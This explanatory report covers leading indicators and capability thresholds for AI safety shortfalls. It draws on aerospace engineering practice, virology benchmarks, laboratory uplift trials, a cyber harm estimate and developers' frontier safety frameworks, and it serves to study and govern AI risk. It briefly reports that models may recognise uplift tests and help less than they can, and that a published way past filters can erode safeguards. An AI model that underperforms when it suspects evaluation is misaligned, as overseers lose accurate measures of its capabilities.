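# Leading indicators of safety shortfalls in AI development: measures, thresholds and combined scores

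## What leading indicators are and how engineering programmes use them

A leading indicator is a measure taken now that predicts a later outcome early enough to change it. A lagging indicator measures an outcome that has already happened, such as a count of accidents. Engineers who build aircraft, satellites and weapons have used leading indicators for decades, because a design flaw can take much longer to fix once the hardware is built. AI developers now test their models during development for much the same reason. The practical question is whether these tests can show that a system will be unsafe before anyone deploys it.

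Whether a measure leads or lags depends on the outcome in question. A count of software defects found in testing is a lagging indicator of how well the programmers did their work, but it can also be a leading indicator of how many defects will reach the customer if earlier projects show a relation between the two. Roedler and Rhodes (2007), in *Systems Engineering Leading Indicators Guide*, explain that leading indicators often use the same raw data as ordinary status reports, but someone reads the trend and forecasts from it. The forecast also has to arrive early enough to act on, so even a perfect one is, for practical purposes, a lagging indicator if it arrives the day before delivery.

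### Technical performance measures

Many of the leading indicators that defence and aerospace engineers use are technical performance measures. A technical performance measure is a technical quantity that a team tests or forecasts during development and compares with a required value. Teams need these measures because they usually cannot test what the buyer cares about until the product exists. *Technical Measurement* (Roedler and Jones, 2005) gives the example of a combat system that must survive a set number of missions. Engineers cannot check this from a drawing, but they can estimate the system's chance of escaping a hit, its speed, and the weight on which its speed depends.

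Their longer example is an imaginary satellite with a required service life of eight years. It needs four orbital corrections a year, plus fuel equal to three more for leaving orbit at the end, for a total of 35. The team calculates that 35 corrections take 17.5 litres of propellant, so each quarter it tracks the volume set aside for the tank as a proxy for service life. A smaller battery frees some room, and the expected service life rises. Then tests show that the thrusters are less efficient than the team had assumed, and the expected service life drops. Tracking tank volume could not have revealed this problem, because the team converted litres to years using a fixed figure for thruster efficiency. Every leading indicator depends on a link like this, which can fail while the indicator's value remains satisfactory.

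In the survey behind Roedler and Jones's guide, projects tracked between 2 and 400 technical performance measures, with an average of 54. NASA requires all its projects to report their remaining margins on mass and electrical power at their main reviews, along with the requests for action that reviewers have raised. Managers with dozens of measures want a summary, and *An Index to Measure a System's Performance Risk* (Garvey and Cho, 2003) proposed a way to combine the measures into one number.

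A hypothetical satellite camera, due for delivery in month 40, shows how a single measure, mass, works. The launcher has room for at most 500 kg, so 500 kg is the threshold, the limiting acceptable value. The buyer would prefer 480 kg, the objective, because every kilogram saved can go to fuel. Payloads tend to gain weight as engineers add cables and brackets that early estimates left out, so the planned profile starts at 420 kg and rises to 480 kg at delivery. The team draws a tolerance band of 20 kg on either side of the profile, which allows for estimation errors and marks how much risk the managers will accept.

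| Review | Month | Planned mass (kg) | Tolerance band (kg) | Measured or estimated mass (kg) | Forecast mass at delivery (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 6 | 420 | 400–440 | 424 | 484 |
| Preliminary design review | 14 | 440 | 420–460 | 452 | 518 |
| Critical design review | 24 | 460 | 440–480 | 482 | 518 |

The forecasts assume that the excess over plan keeps growing at the rate seen since the first review. At month 6 there is only one measurement, so the forecast carries the 4 kg excess forward unchanged. At month 14 the payload is 12 kg heavier than planned, which is inside the band, so a manager who looked only at that number would see no reason to act. But the excess has grown by 1 kg a month, and another 26 months of that would bring the payload to 518 kg, which is more than the launcher can carry. The measured mass doesn't leave the band until month 24, so the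 forecast gives warning ten months earlier, when most of the structure exists only as drawings.

Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and the alarm at month 14 could come entirely from one late estimate for the cabling. For this reason, Roedler, Rhodes and colleagues (2010), in *Systems Engineering Leading Indicators Guide*, the second version of the same handbook, advise teams to report each value with its margin of error. The choice of band matters at least as much. Roedler and Jones give an illustrative colour scheme in which a deviation of up to 5% is green, 5 to 10% is yellow and anything worse is red. Under that scheme the camera would be green at all three reviews and still be too heavy to fly, because even the forecast of 518 kg is less than 4% over the threshold. Roedler and Jones add that different measures may need different bands.

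When a measured or forecast value leaves the band, the team investigates and, if the problem is real, takes corrective action. It might switch to a lighter structure or take some of the weight allowance from another component. Roedler and colleagues want teams to settle the response in advance, because managers who start deliberating only after the alarm may end up in "management paralysis". If meeting a requirement would cost too much or take too long, Roedler and Jones would have the team reconsider the requirement. That is sensible for a camera's weight limit if the buyer can afford a bigger rocket, but harder to accept for a safety limit.

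### From status report to prediction

The *Systems Engineering Leading Indicators Guide* was meant to make this kind of forecasting standard practice. It grew out of a workshop that the US Air Force and a research consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held in June 2004. A trial version appeared in December 2005, version 1.0 followed in 2007 with thirteen indicators, and the 2010 version had eighteen. One of the eighteen is based on technical performance measures. Most of the others concern the engineering work itself, such as how fast the requirements are changing or how many problems from the last review remain open.

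Each indicator links a condition to a predicted behaviour, with a stated confidence and time period. Roedler and colleagues add a rating called strength, which reflects how often the indicator's predictions have been correct in that organisation. A new indicator has a strength of zero, even if it predicts with certainty that a project will fail in three months, so managers should not rely on it. Both versions describe a modest success, in which one pilot team tracked how quickly its requirements were settling and moved a major review from a fixed date to the point at which they had settled enough. The editors think the review would probably have failed on the original date, which may well be true but was not tested.

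The Naval Air Systems Command, which manages aircraft development for the US Navy, ran a more demanding test, described in an appendix to the 2010 version. Its analysts used monthly weight and cost data from past aircraft programmes to test whether growth in an aircraft's empty weight predicts growth in the programme's total cost. They fitted a separate line for each stage of development, then checked each line by removing one whole programme at a time and fitting again. The check failed badly for aircraft that take off vertically, because removing one of the six programmes changed the sign of the slope.

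The analysts had also decided how accurate the tool must be for each use. If its typical error was 20% or less, it could show managers a specific figure for expected cost growth. Between 20% and 50%, it could only sort programmes into green, yellow and red, and above 50% they would discard it. By 2010 the weight tool's typical error was still above 20%, so the Navy used the three colours. Yellow starts at the overrun that obliges a programme to notify Congress, and red starts at the organisation's own average overrun, so a programme with a slightly below-average overrun can still be yellow.

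This is close to the best case for a leading indicator, because weight is easy to measure, the analysts had full records of finished programmes and their outcomes, and earlier research had already linked weight to cost. Even so, they got a signal that someone should investigate rather than a forecast to plan by. That result is probably the right starting point for anyone hoping for precise warnings about AI safety.

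### What changes when the system is an AI model

AI development also has stages. In a training run, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that make it up, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The next stage is usually internal use, when the company's own staff work with the model. The company then releases it, either to customers through a product or to everyone as a downloadable file, which can't be recalled once others have copied it.

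Testers can run capability tests, which are sets of tasks for finding out what a model can do, at any of these stages. The tests that matter most for safety concern dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Testers also look for dangerous tendencies, which are harmful things the model is inclined to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users. Developers guard against both with safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent or limit harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a rule about which customers get access. Several companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Under such a framework, a developer might commit to stronger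 filters and tighter security before it releases a model that can give a beginner serious help with a pathogen. Some frameworks add lower alert thresholds to leave time to respond.

Testing a checkpoint resembles a design review, with the advantage that testers have a working model where aircraft engineers may have only a drawing. But a working model can already do harm. If a checkpoint is good at attacking networks, it has that ability while staff are trying it out, before any customer has seen it. For some harms, then, a warning has to arrive before internal use, and a test just before release comes too late. Release also doesn't fix the final value, the way delivery does for the camera. Customers connect a model to new tools and find better ways of instructing it, so what it can do in practice may keep growing for months.

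The deeper difference is that a technical performance measure comes with a plan. It tracks a quantity that a team is trying to bring to a required value, and the planned profile gives the value it should have at each review. Nobody is trying to raise a model's skill at making pathogens to the threshold. That skill tends to come with things the developer does want, such as a good knowledge of biology, and no specification sets its final value in advance.

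Weight, like a dangerous skill, can be an unwanted by-product, because a camera's useful parts also make it heavier. But engineers can give each component a share of the 500 kg and add up the results, whereas a developer has no way to allot a share of a dangerous skill to each portion of the training data. The developer often learns how much of the skill a model has only by testing it.

That leaves the method without one of its main parts. Roedler and Jones advise against choosing any parameter whose values over time the team cannot project. Taken literally, their rule would exclude dangerous capabilities, which would be absurd, so AI developers have to replace the planned profile with something else. The trend across earlier models is the obvious substitute, and it is usable, but a departure from it has a different meaning. A camera that is heavier than planned means the team has missed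 its target, whereas a model that is more capable than the trend implied means the forecast was wrong, and nobody can be sure that the next forecast will be better.

AI developers also mostly lack the kind of historical data that the Navy's analysts used, because few AI models have been through the full cycle from early test score to known harm. So far, developers have had little except expert opinion for setting thresholds, which Roedler and Rhodes accept as a stopgap where an organisation lacks such data but warn against relying on for long.

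For AI models, the limit also moves. The launcher can carry 500 kg whatever the camera team does, but the level of capability at which an AI model becomes unsafe depends on the safeguards around it. A system has a safety shortfall when its dangerous capabilities or tendencies exceed what its safeguards can handle. If C is the model's capability and S is the highest capability that the current safeguards can handle, the margin is S − C, and a shortfall begins when the margin falls below zero.

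Suppose that C is 40, 55 and 70 at three successive checkpoints, and S is 60, 65 and 70. A team that tracked only its safeguards would see steady improvement. But capability gains 15 points per checkpoint and the safeguards gain only 5, so the margin falls from 20 to 10 to zero. A team that measured both could have predicted at the second checkpoint that, at that rate, the margin would be gone by the third.

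The margin can also disappear without any change in the model. If someone publishes a way to get past the filters just after the second checkpoint, S might drop from 65 to 50 overnight while C stays at 55, as if the launcher had lost some of its lift while the camera stayed the same. Even good capability tests would not detect this change, so a developer has to keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.

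The arithmetic is easy in the example only because both quantities are on the same scale, and in practice they aren't. Testers might report capability as the percentage of tasks a model completes, and a safeguard's strength as the hours a skilled attacker needs to get past it. Developers can't subtract one from the other, so they have to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for the capability. That judgement depends on how well each measurement represents what could cause harm.

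## Choosing indicators that stand for a real risk

The satellite team in the last section had a formula for converting litres of propellant into years of service, but nobody has one for converting a virology test score into a number of people harmed. Anyone who wants an indicator of a real risk does better to start from the harm and work back to the measurement than to start from existing tests.

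### From a harm to a measurement

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They begin by specifying who harms whom and by what method. For example, "a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom" describes events that an analyst can list, while "AI makes cybercrime worse" is too vague. Their example categories for cyberattacks alone give 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, so they discard the implausible ones and favour those that resemble past incidents.

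Next they work backwards from the harm to the events it requires, and they keep splitting these into smaller steps until an expert could estimate the chance of success at each. But if a step is very narrow, experts may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, and their combined estimates may not match any attack that could actually happen. Once they have the steps, they look for tests whose tasks resemble them.

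The choice of indicator also depends on which step most limits the chance of harm. In an imaginary attack, the attacker has an 80% chance of planning correctly, then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 20% chance of delivery. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A model that made planning perfect would raise this only to 1%, while a model that raised the laboratory step to 40% would raise it to 6.4%, eight times the original figure. A developer who tested only planning would see the score reach its maximum while the risk rose by a quarter, and would miss the much larger increase from the laboratory step. After that increase, delivery would be the least likely step to succeed, so the developer would have to reconsider which indicators to watch.

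This multiplication assumes only one way through each step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that a real attacker may have several ways to obtain material or deliver it. If the imaginary attacker had a second, independent means of delivery with the same 20% chance of success, the overall chance of delivery would be 36%, even though neither route had become easier. Evidence that one route is hard therefore doesn't show that the whole step is hard.

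### Four kinds of indicator

Most published indicators concern capability. A score on a test of virology troubleshooting is an example.

A model's tendencies need to be measured separately from its capabilities, because a model that can do something harmful won't necessarily do it when asked. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure is needed because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. Capability and tendency scores can both serve as key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for a source of risk.

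A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several commercial models to solve the kind of biology problems that could also help someone do harm. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting such information despite the models' safeguards. This result is self-reported, but it is hard to reconcile with the safeguards working.

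A refusal rate is also partly a control indicator if people can reach the model only through the company's own service. But Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. Its 88.9% refusal rate describes the model as Reflection AI released it, and is poor evidence of how the model would behave after someone trained it to stop refusing.

The fourth kind of indicator measures how well the developer runs its safety programme. NASA projects report how many of their reviewers' requests are still open, and an AI developer could similarly report the share of planned tests it has completed or the number of serious safety findings still unresolved. These counts can be misleading. For example, a developer that has finished 18 of 20 planned tests a week before release is 90% done, but the two remaining tests may be the only ones that involve human participants.

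Delay is another sign of trouble in a programme. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran a laboratory trial counted four new frontier models that companies launched during it. A bad record on any of these counts is a reason to doubt the other indicators, since their values may be incomplete or out of date, but even an excellent record on all of them does not show that a developer's model is safe.

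### Three criteria for a key risk indicator

Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as their key risk indicators and select them by three criteria. First, a benchmark must be unsaturated, with the best models still scoring well below the maximum, leaving room to distinguish between them. Second, the research community must have validated it, which they judge from signs such as citations and a place on influential leaderboards. Third, its tasks must be relevant to the risk. They should match what the attacker does in the scenario, and experts in the field should confirm the match before anyone uses the scores for estimates.

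The second criterion is the weakest because citations show only that researchers use a test, and a widely used test may not predict harm. The Navy's analysts in the last section could check whether weight predicted cost because they had records of finished aircraft programmes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI for a comparable check. In a smaller check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack scenario and asked a security expert to review it. The expert objected to all three, which suggests a careful review but doesn't show that the other nine were right.

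The criteria also conflict, because models improve while a test gathers citations. According to METR, models beat most biology benchmarks within months, so a test is often close to saturation by the time it is widely cited. Cost matters too. Murray and colleagues consider expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, and studies of people working with a model, more comprehensive than benchmarks, but they use benchmarks because these are cheap and work on every new model. That is a reasonable choice for a first version of the method, but it means that cost has influenced which risks get an indicator.

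Relevance deserves the most weight. If a test measures the wrong step, scores on it can rise for years with no effect on the risk, even if the test is unsaturated and widely cited. A saturated test of the right step at least shows that models have mastered that step.

### The biology tests

Anterola and colleagues applied the three criteria to biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning, through obtaining and preparing a biological agent, to delivery and avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly concern planning and laboratory knowledge, and no indicator on their list is specific to delivery. The table shows four of the indicators they examined.

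| Indicator | What it measures | Published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Written answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions | About 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 22% for human experts | Involves no laboratory work |
| Long-form biothreat questions | Knowledge needed for planning | Saturated | Can no longer separate models |
| Sequence-to-function modelling | Biological design on a computer | Anthropic's Mythos Preview above the 75th percentile of human participants | Only Anthropic has used it |
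| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Scores of people's protocols with a model, relative to those without | 1.82 times, then 1.97 times, then a decline | Small samples, no confidence intervals, hard for outsiders to repeat |

The Virology Capabilities Test meets all three criteria better than anything else on their list, but the experts' score of 22% is partly a result of how the test is marked. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question offers between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out every correct one. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions fully right, and someone who judges 90% correctly will get just over half. The model's lead is still large, but the experts knew most of the material.

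A score of 52% is far enough below the maximum that the test can still show which of two models is better, but the test has lost its more important use as evidence that models are not yet dangerous. According to METR's account, companies could once make that case by citing benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was already outscoring 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. After that, a higher score could only increase concern, though nobody knew by how much.

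OpenAI has acknowledged that its models saturate the long-form questions, and Anterola and colleagues therefore exclude them as a main indicator. The result still provides some information. If models answer nearly every planning question testers ask, a lack of planning knowledge probably no longer stops an attacker with access to such a model, and the tests that matter are those of later stages.

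Uplift trials come closer to the harm because they measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. An uplift of 2 means that people with the model scored twice as high as people without it, and Anthropic had set 2 in advance as the level of concern. Its trials gave 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

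Anterola and colleagues warn against reading these results as a steady approach to the limit followed by a lucky decline, because the samples were small and Anthropic published the figures without confidence intervals. If the uncertainty were only 0.2 either way, the first two results would be compatible with no change, and each would also be compatible with a true value above 2. The decline is also harder to interpret because recent models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that recognised an uplift trial might help less than it could.

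### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that METR's account describes. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading mid-2025 models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

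The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. Very few experts had expected this. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

The trial had few successes, which limits what it can show. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it. The team calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

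The intermediate results lean towards a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little in the laboratory, and probably didn't help them enormously.

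In computer-based biology, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which condition they were in, but even the low end of the interval is a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

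### Why high test scores and a null trial can both be true

This may be partly because the trial missed a real effect, which its wide interval allows. But there are also good reasons to expect a gap between the scores and laboratory performance even in a much larger trial.

A benchmark tests a model by itself, on questions that experts have written in technical language. A novice using a model has to notice a problem, describe it, and judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with the same models, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the capability that the tests had measured. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models to troubleshoot. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at the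 cell task, so more use would not obviously have helped.

Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which people usually learn by watching and repeating. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many readers took the null result as evidence that the need for practical skill would remain a barrier, regardless of what information the models could provide.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) cast doubt on that reading in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many of them had also requested wrong items, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their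 last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

Twelve of the 56 participants succeeded (21%), which suggests that most people failed at the hands-on work. Among the 29 who chose correctly, the same 12 successes make a rate of 41%, which suggests that far fewer failed at the hands-on work and that the models' bad advice contributed to the low overall result. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with the research institute RAND, also helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in whether such tests predict anything. Still, the counts come from the participants' own notebooks, and they indicate that much of the failure occurred at a step that involves no manual skill.

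This matters because bad advice is a barrier that better models remove. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect future trials to show greater uplift. That prediction still needs to be tested in a new laboratory trial, but it is a strong reason not to apply the null result to models more than a year newer than those in the original trial.

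Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. In the trial's control group, five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which gives this argument some support. But they worked in a laboratory that someone else had stocked, and the organisers had partly simplified the tasks.

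Benchmarks and trials are good for different predictions. A benchmark can show within days of training that a new model has more knowledge than the last one. While models score below experts, it can also give some assurance that they won't replace expert help. Once models score as well as experts, a benchmark can't show how much more a novice will achieve with them. A trial can show this for people like its participants using models like those it tested, but its results come late. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

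METR's account proposes combining benchmarks with trials, run about twice a year to check how informative the benchmark scores are. Each trial would add to the indicator's strength, defined in the last section as its record of correct predictions. That record is still very short. Participants who could use models including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which score about 35% and 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, showed little or no gain in the laboratory. Frontier models had reached about 52% by April 2026, and a single trial is not enough to extrapolate what that score means. The proposal also works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models such as Beam.

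### The distance between a proxy and the outcome

The laboratory trial, like the test scores, is only a proxy for the real risk. Its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine their separate tasks into one project, and none of them was trying to hurt anyone. They were also all novices, and people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model because they can ask better questions.

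The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to estimate the remaining gap between the proxy and the harm. It asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans. So in their judgement, even a fivefold change in the closest available proxy would mean a much smaller proportional change in the harm itself. A doubling would still be very serious, and the estimate is entirely opinion.

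Data is unlikely to replace that opinion. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check a model of them against real outcomes. They also found no biology test that is unsaturated, accepted by the community and able to cover the whole path to harm. Cyber risk is easier to study because there are many past attacks to learn from, and because evaluators can build a practice network and watch an AI model try to take it over from beginning to end.

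Some newer tests come closer to laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. Its developers also had a model write and run instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, which tests built on polished published figures may miss. The robot demonstration matters most for choosing indicators, because if machines can take over the handling, a lack of practical skill will hold back fewer attackers. A developer that relies on that barrier needs to measure what its models can do with laboratory equipment as well as what they can tell a person.

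## Setting thresholds that leave time to respond

After choosing an indicator, a developer has to decide which value should trigger action. The camera team in the first section took its 500 kg limit from the launcher. A virology score has no such limit, so the developer has to decide how much harm would be tolerable and work out what level of capability could cause that much. It then has to set an alarm far enough below that level to leave time to respond.

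### From tolerable harm to a capability level

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold sets the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

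Other industries use risk thresholds directly. American aviation regulators allow failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely at most once per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend a longer process, in which a developer or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, much like the attack scenarios in the last section. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Most decisions then depend on the capability threshold, because testers can measure a capability much more reliably than anyone can estimate a risk.

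Starting with risk puts different dangers on one scale. A developer that sets its biology and cyber thresholds by intuition might tolerate ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without knowing it. A risk threshold also commits the developer to a limit before it sees the results, when it has less reason to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might attack. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. For instance, a company with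 good reason to distrust its risk estimate could keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too loose.

This is probably the right advice while estimates are so poor, but it partly undermines the advance commitment, because a company that may set aside estimates it distrusts will most easily distrust the inconvenient ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no assessor can steer the final figure.

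Someone also has to choose the tolerable level of risk, and other industries offer little guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer that sets a separate limit for each danger has to divide one overall limit among them, or the total risk it allows will grow with every danger it adds.

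### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried this route for cyber risk. They divide attacks into pathways, such as phishing for passwords or ransomware against large firms. The expected harm from a pathway in a year is the number of attempts (N), times the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm from each success (h). A model's added harm is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the pathways:

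added harm = Σ [(N × P × h) with the model − (N × P × h) without the model]

The estimate subtracts the baseline because most cybercrime would happen anyway. For password phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. It also assumes that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20%, or 16 million attempts. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

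| Pathway | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Basic malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
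| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four rarer pathways | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million or more | $0.25 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their total of $67.9 billion with $1 billion, the damage at which California's law on frontier AI treats an incident as catastrophic. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law concerns a single incident and their total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

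Only two of the inputs come from outside evidence. One is the baseline of $500 billion for all cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other is the 60% success rate against large firms, which comes from a test of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. The team guessed everything else, including the number of extra attempts and the other success rates. They chose the baseline figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion.

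Even the 60% is uncertain. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each phase of such an attack, most of them taken from a ransomware study, they get 8.4% for the same quantity. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

Two other assumptions affect the total in opposite directions. The calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders from AI. If AI-assisted defence prevented 75% of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The table also counts only the extra attempts, which leaves out any benefit to existing criminals from the model. If existing phishers also improved, from the assumed baseline of 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing alone would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

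A developer can use these numbers to convert a harm limit into a test score, at least for attacks on large firms. Each of the 7,500 extra attempts would cause $4 million of harm if it succeeded, so the added harm is $30 billion times the success rate. A limit of $1 billion a year therefore corresponds to a success rate of one in 30, or about 3.3%, which the developer could use as a capability threshold on the simulated network.

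The conversion no longer works once the total includes the other pathways. Phishing, malware, email fraud and small-firm ransomware contribute $49.65 billion, whatever the result of the network test. By this calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion of harm, so no test score could bring the total under $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues instead propose setting the threshold at any full completion of the attack within a fixed computing budget. They justify this by pointing out that earlier models never succeeded and newer ones sometimes do, and they say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

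The harm estimate is more useful for working out what safeguards must achieve. To bring the estimated harm down from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to 1.5% of its level under open public access. That percentage depends on all the guesses behind the harm estimate, but it gives an auditor something to check, such as how often criminals get through the developer's identity checks. The same team didn't estimate a total for biology because there are too few past attacks to draw on.

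### How three developers word their thresholds

Developers mostly state their thresholds in words, not numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds alongside the safeguards they require. The table paraphrases the thresholds for deliberate misuse in the versions current in mid-2026.

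| Developer | Biology, lower threshold | Biology, upper threshold | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
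| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | Gives people with basic technical training significant help to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | None |

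The three lower biology thresholds are similar in meaning because they all concern people without much expertise or money. The companies' thresholds differ more in what they measure. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which makes it nearly a risk threshold, although the company does not quantify "severe". OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do. A model that could automate attacks but was available to few criminals could therefore cross OpenAI's cyber threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

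Each developer also measures added risk against a different baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its upper threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers should choose the baseline carefully, because a company that compares itself with its competitors' models can justify almost any release once those competitors have been reckless.

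Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold had a practical effect in April 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as High for cyber risk after it completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but there was no cyber threshold for it to cross.

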